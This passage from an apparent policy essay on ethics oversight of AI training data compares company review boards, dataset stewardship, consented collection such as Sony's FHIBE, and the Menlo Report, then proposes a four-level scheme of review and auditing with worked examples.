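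Commitments are only useful if someone enforces them. A team building a workplace stress sensor satisfied the panel partly by promising to explain the sensor's privacy features in every paper, but that promise would not stop a company from copying the sensor without those features. Waeiss and colleagues point to the European Research Council, which has a similar process and, for ethically complex projects, writes researchers' promises into the grant contract. They also concede that this kind of review is hard to scale without turning it into a checklist.

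Most foundation model developers never apply for a grant. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that a company could tie review to something else its researchers need, such as permission to hire staff. For a large training run, the obvious choice would be computing time. If its managers were willing, a company could easily withhold computing time until a panel had seen the data plan.

### Review boards for companies

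Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, proposed in 2013 that companies set up "Consumer Subject Review Boards" modeled loosely on IRBs. According to Metcalf and colleagues, these boards would give users of data-driven internet services some say over how companies use their data. Omer Tene, Jules Polonetsky and Joseph Jerome proposed two review tracks, one inside the company and one outside it.

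Such boards would work where the data and engineers are, and could consider group harm without waiting for Congress. But users' representatives might not speak for Jo, who may never have used the product that a developer trains on her posts. Metcalf and colleagues also warn that voluntary review could be hard to enforce. They say companies often review a product after building it but before launching it, which would be too late for training data.

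Microsoft's research division has had an ethics review program since 2013 that considers effects on communities and society as well as individuals, which shows that a company's review can cover more than an IRB's. *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* describes a more modest tool, a form for assessing a project's possible social effects. Its designers developed it with 25 industry researchers and 16 people experienced in such assessments, then tried it with 15 research interns. Such a form may help staff notice a problem, but it doesn't give anyone the authority to act.

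Large AI developers publish much more about how they test finished models than about who approves their training data. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether anyone at these companies has the power to remove a patients' forum from a crawl.

Members of an outside board can at least resign in public. In 2022 Axon, which makes Tasers, announced plans for a Taser-armed drone, although most of its AI ethics board had advised against even a limited trial. The company paused the project only when nine members resigned.

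### Looking after a dataset once it exists

Some researchers focus more on what happens after a dataset is released. They want its creators to act as stewards by documenting its contents, setting terms of access, answering removal requests and telling users clearly if the dataset is withdrawn. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) shows how serious the harms can be when nobody does this.

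Peng and colleagues sampled 946 papers that cited three datasets of people's faces or bodies, or versions derived from them. Two of the datasets, Duke's campus footage and MS-Celeb-1M, had been withdrawn in 2019. MS-Celeb-1M contained photographs of celebrities and other people that Microsoft researchers had scraped from the web. The sample, about a fifth of the papers, still included 73 uses of the Duke data and 54 of the Microsoft data in work published in 2020. If the sample was typical, the full totals were around 365 and 270.

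| | Duke footage | MS-Celeb-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the original after withdrawal | None found | Available on two file-sharing and archive sites |
| Derived datasets still online with original images | 2 | 5 |
| Online repositories still offering models trained on it | None found | 20 |
| Explanation from its creators | A researcher apologized, but not through official channels | "the research challenge is over" |

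The explanations probably made things worse. A student who found a dead link had no official notice to stop using the data, and some people asked for copies on Reddit. By contrast, when MIT withdrew Tiny Images, its creators asked everyone to stop using it and delete their copies.

A later count is lower, which seems hopeful, but the fall may be much smaller than it looks. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four GitHub projects using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with the 21 that Peng and colleagues had found earlier. Their search looked for particular kinds of model known to be trained on the photographs, while the later study searched for the dataset's name. The later search could easily have missed projects that used the photographs without naming the dataset prominently.

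Licenses did not control how the data was used either. Microsoft had licensed its dataset only for noncommercial research, but just three of the 21 repositories with models trained on it passed on that restriction. Peng and colleagues quote an online comment that nearly everyone assumes data licenses do not apply to models, "because it would be extremely inconvenient if they did." A license on Jo's posts would therefore need explicit terms on whether it covers models trained on them, and someone would need to enforce it.

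The third dataset, Labeled Faces in the Wild, shows why approval at the start is not enough. Its creators released it in 2007 as a test for face recognition. In 2010 the best program was right 84.5 percent of the time on the easiest version of the test, so few companies had much use for the technology. By 2021 the best score was 99.9 percent, and companies were advertising their results. Commercial systems produced 3 of the 38 scores posted on the dataset's website before 2014 and 41 of the 49 posted after 2016. A board that approved the dataset in 2007 could hardly have predicted this, but a steward could have changed the terms as the technology improved.

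Peng and colleagues recommend that dataset creators state which uses they forbid, put the files in a permanent repository and consider requests for risky data one by one. They also suggest that conferences review plans for a dataset before anyone collects it, which would fix the worst weakness of current conference reviews. They acknowledge that these recommendations depend on goodwill, and dataset creators told them that their work is already undervalued. Only six of the 60 papers they checked specified where to get the data, so even a conscientious steward would have trouble finding out who was using a dataset.

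### Asking people and paying them

Sony's research division, Sony AI, tried to build a dataset without scraping. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes the result, FHIBE, which contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. Developers can use it to check whether image software works equally well for different people.

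Participants sent in pictures of themselves and reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry. They agreed to specific uses of their images and personal information, on terms that Sony designed to comply with European data protection law. They can withdraw at any time and keep their payment, and Sony has promised to replace withdrawn pictures so that the dataset stays as large and varied as possible. Users of the dataset may not try to identify the people in it. Staff used an image generator to paint over bystanders who had not consented, along with details such as license plates, and then checked every picture by hand.

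The people photographed received a median payment of 12 times the applicable minimum wage for the estimated time. That is generous, but about 72 percent of the images come from lower-middle-income countries, where such a payment may be hard to turn down. Sony AI's *The FHIBE Team* (2025) says the work took three years. Nature Asia's *人工知能:より公平な人間画像データセットを目指して* (2025), a press summary in Japanese, describes the process as difficult and costly.

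FHIBE was still useful as a test because it confirmed known biases and revealed new ones, such as poorer performance on older people. This is good evidence against the claim that researchers must scrape faces to study fairness. But the dataset is thin in places. Xiang and colleagues divide its subjects into 1,234 combinations of age group, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone, and the median combination has only nine images. Only 4.4 percent of the images came from Europe.

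CommonPool, a pretraining dataset, has more than a million times as many images as FHIBE, so a developer could not realistically recruit people for a dataset of that size in the same way. Consent also does not give participants full control over later use. If a participant withdraws, Sony can replace the photograph in its own copy, but a developer who downloaded the earlier version has to delete it too. Asking people for consent works best for evaluation and for small fine-tuning datasets, where each person's contribution matters more.

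### The Menlo Report's question

The Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012, adapts the Belmont principles to research on computers and networks. It tells researchers to look for anyone their work might harm, including people who are not its targets or do not count as human subjects, and to plan what to do if harm occurs.

For a 2015 study of internet censorship, Sam Burnett and Nick Feamster built Encore, a system that placed hidden code on ordinary web pages. When someone opened one of these pages, the code made their browser try to fetch something from a site their government might be blocking. Review boards at two universities declined to review the project formally because they did not consider it human subjects research. But the code could have made people in repressive countries appear to be looking for banned material without their knowledge.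 Asking the Menlo Report's question would have made this risk obvious.

For a model trained on Jo's forum, the question would cover Jo, her employer's other staff with the same illness, and the insurance applicant who has never heard of the forum. It works at any scale because a reviewer can identify the kinds of people who might suffer without listing each one. The drawbacks are that almost any capable model might harm somebody, and that the Menlo Report is guidance no company has to follow. The question is a good way to decide which projects need closer review, but another body would have to carry out that review.

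### How the proposals compare

The table describes each proposal on its own, without the changes its supporters might later add.

| Proposal | Reaches companies | Acts before collection | Weighs group harm | Copes with millions | Follows data after release | Can stop or change work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider Common Rule | Only with federal involvement | Yes | Very little | Poorly | Rarely | Yes |
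| Review before funding | Only if they seek the grant | Usually | Yes | Yes | Through annual reports | Yes, by advising the funder |
| Company review board | Yes | If the company chooses | If the company chooses | Yes | For the company's own data | Only if managers agree |
| Dataset stewardship | If they respect the terms | No | Partly | Yes | Yes, but copies escape | By refusing access |
| Consented collection | If they choose it | Yes | No | No | Partly, through withdrawal | People can refuse or withdraw |
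| Menlo Report's question | If they choose it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |

Only the first two proposals give outsiders much power over a project, and neither covers companies that fund their own work. European data protection law does cover those companies, but it usually leaves them to assess their own projects first. The remaining proposals depend heavily on the data holder's willingness to cooperate.

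### A scheme with four levels

One way to combine the proposals is to ask the Menlo Report's question about every project and base the amount of oversight on the answer. The same rules would apply to companies and universities.

1. Anyone could read, count or analyze public pages without approval, as long as they did not contact the people concerned, investigate particular individuals or release a collection about them.
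2. Anyone who released a dataset about people would have to act as its steward. They would put it in a permanent repository with documentation, say whether the terms cover trained models, provide a way to request removal and announce any withdrawal clearly.
3. A developer collecting data on the scale of the web would file its sources and exclusions with a regulator before starting. An independent auditor would inspect a random sample before training and test afterward whether the model repeats personal information. The regulator could order changes or a delay.
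4. An independent board would have to approve projects that single out a sensitive group, profile particular people or deceive anyone. It would expect researchers to ask for consent, or at least for the permission of the site's moderators, unless they could show that asking would defeat the purpose of the research.

A project could fall under more than one level. The first level would protect most of the free inquiry that opponents of IRBs want to defend, and the last would limit boards to projects small enough for them to understand.

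### A web-scale pretraining run

Suppose a company plans to crawl three billion pages to pretrain a language model. Before the crawl, it files a list of the kinds of site it will skip. The regulator tells the company to add patients' forums to the list, so the crawler never copies the posts there. This protects patients much more than a chance to object later would, and the company loses very little text.

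Some health stories will still get in through personal blogs and forums that the filter misses, so the auditor also examines a random sample. If one page in a million contains a certain kind of private record, such as a scanned medical letter, the full crawl has about 3,000 such pages. The chance that a sample of *n* pages includes none of them is roughly e^(−*n*/1,000,000), which is 37 percent for a sample of one million pages and about 5 percent for three million. Software would have to do most of the searching, with people checking what it flags, as in the CommonPool audit. If the software misses half the letters, the auditor needs twice the sample for the same confidence.

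After training, the auditor tries to extract personal information from the model. The company keeps an index of the web addresses it copied from, so that someone can check whether a page is in the dataset and have it removed from the next training run. A removal request would not change the existing model. The company could add a filter that blocks certain outputs, but anyone who had downloaded the model's weights could run it without the filter.

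Group harm is the hardest part. The regulator cannot foresee every use of a general model, but it can require the company to forbid some uses, such as screening insurance applicants for undisclosed illness, and to cut off customers who break the rule. This would work for a model that customers reach through the company's servers, but it would be much weaker for one that anyone can download.

### A small dataset of health posts

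Suppose a start-up wants 500 posts from Jo's forum to test whether its chatbot recognizes a worsening illness. The forum is open and the start-up has no federal money, so the Common Rule would not apply. Under the four-level scheme, the start-up would need a board's approval because it has deliberately chosen a group of patients.

The board first asks whether the start-up needs real posts. The start-up might recruit volunteers instead, as Sony did, though people who write for a company may describe their illness differently from people asking friends for help. If the board agrees that real posts are necessary, the start-up asks the moderators for permission and posts a notice giving members a month to refuse. It leaves out Jo's post if she objects. From the posts it keeps, it removes usernames, towns and hospitals, and it does not print exact quotations that a reader could search for online.

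The board also forbids a public release. Other researchers can apply for access but must agree not to identify anyone or use the posts to train a screening tool. After a year, someone visits the start-up and checks where the files are. Nobody seems to have done a similar check at Duke until journalists got involved.

A university lab would follow the same steps for the same posts. Even if it already had a copy of the forum in a large crawl, it would need approval before picking out those 500 posts. Otherwise a developer could avoid the fourth level by collecting everything first and selecting the patients afterward.

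### Where the scheme could fail

A dishonest developer could leave sites off its list, and an auditor who saw only the files the company provided might never know. Auditors also have a reason to please the companies that pay them. The regulator could choose the auditor and bill the company, and it could protect employees who report hidden datasets. Neither measure would apply to a developer that crawled from another country and never did business in the United States.

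People would dispute which sources count as sensitive. A forum about Crohn's disease clearly does, but a running club's forum may contain just as much about its members' health. Boards would get too many projects if regulators interpreted "sensitive" broadly, but researchers could work around a fixed list of topics.

Independent auditors would need particular protection, since a project like the CommonPool audit might require approval under the fourth level. A board could decide such cases within days if the auditors promised not to release names, but setting a deadline in the rules would be safer than trusting it to hurry. Small developers would also find filings and audits harder to afford, although a size threshold could exempt most of them from the third level.

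The scheme would do little about data that companies have already collected. Regulators and boards would also have to make political judgments about group harm, with no agreed way to choose who speaks for a group. Stanford's experience suggests that faculty can discuss these matters usefully with willing colleagues, but it is weak evidence of how well a regulator would work with a company that had billions of dollars at stake.

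Congress would probably have to pass a law before anyone could impose the third level on private developers, or the fourth on companies such as the start-up. Even without a new law, universities could require approval for small collections of sensitive posts, funders could write stewardship into grant contracts, and AI companies could let outside auditors sample their training data.
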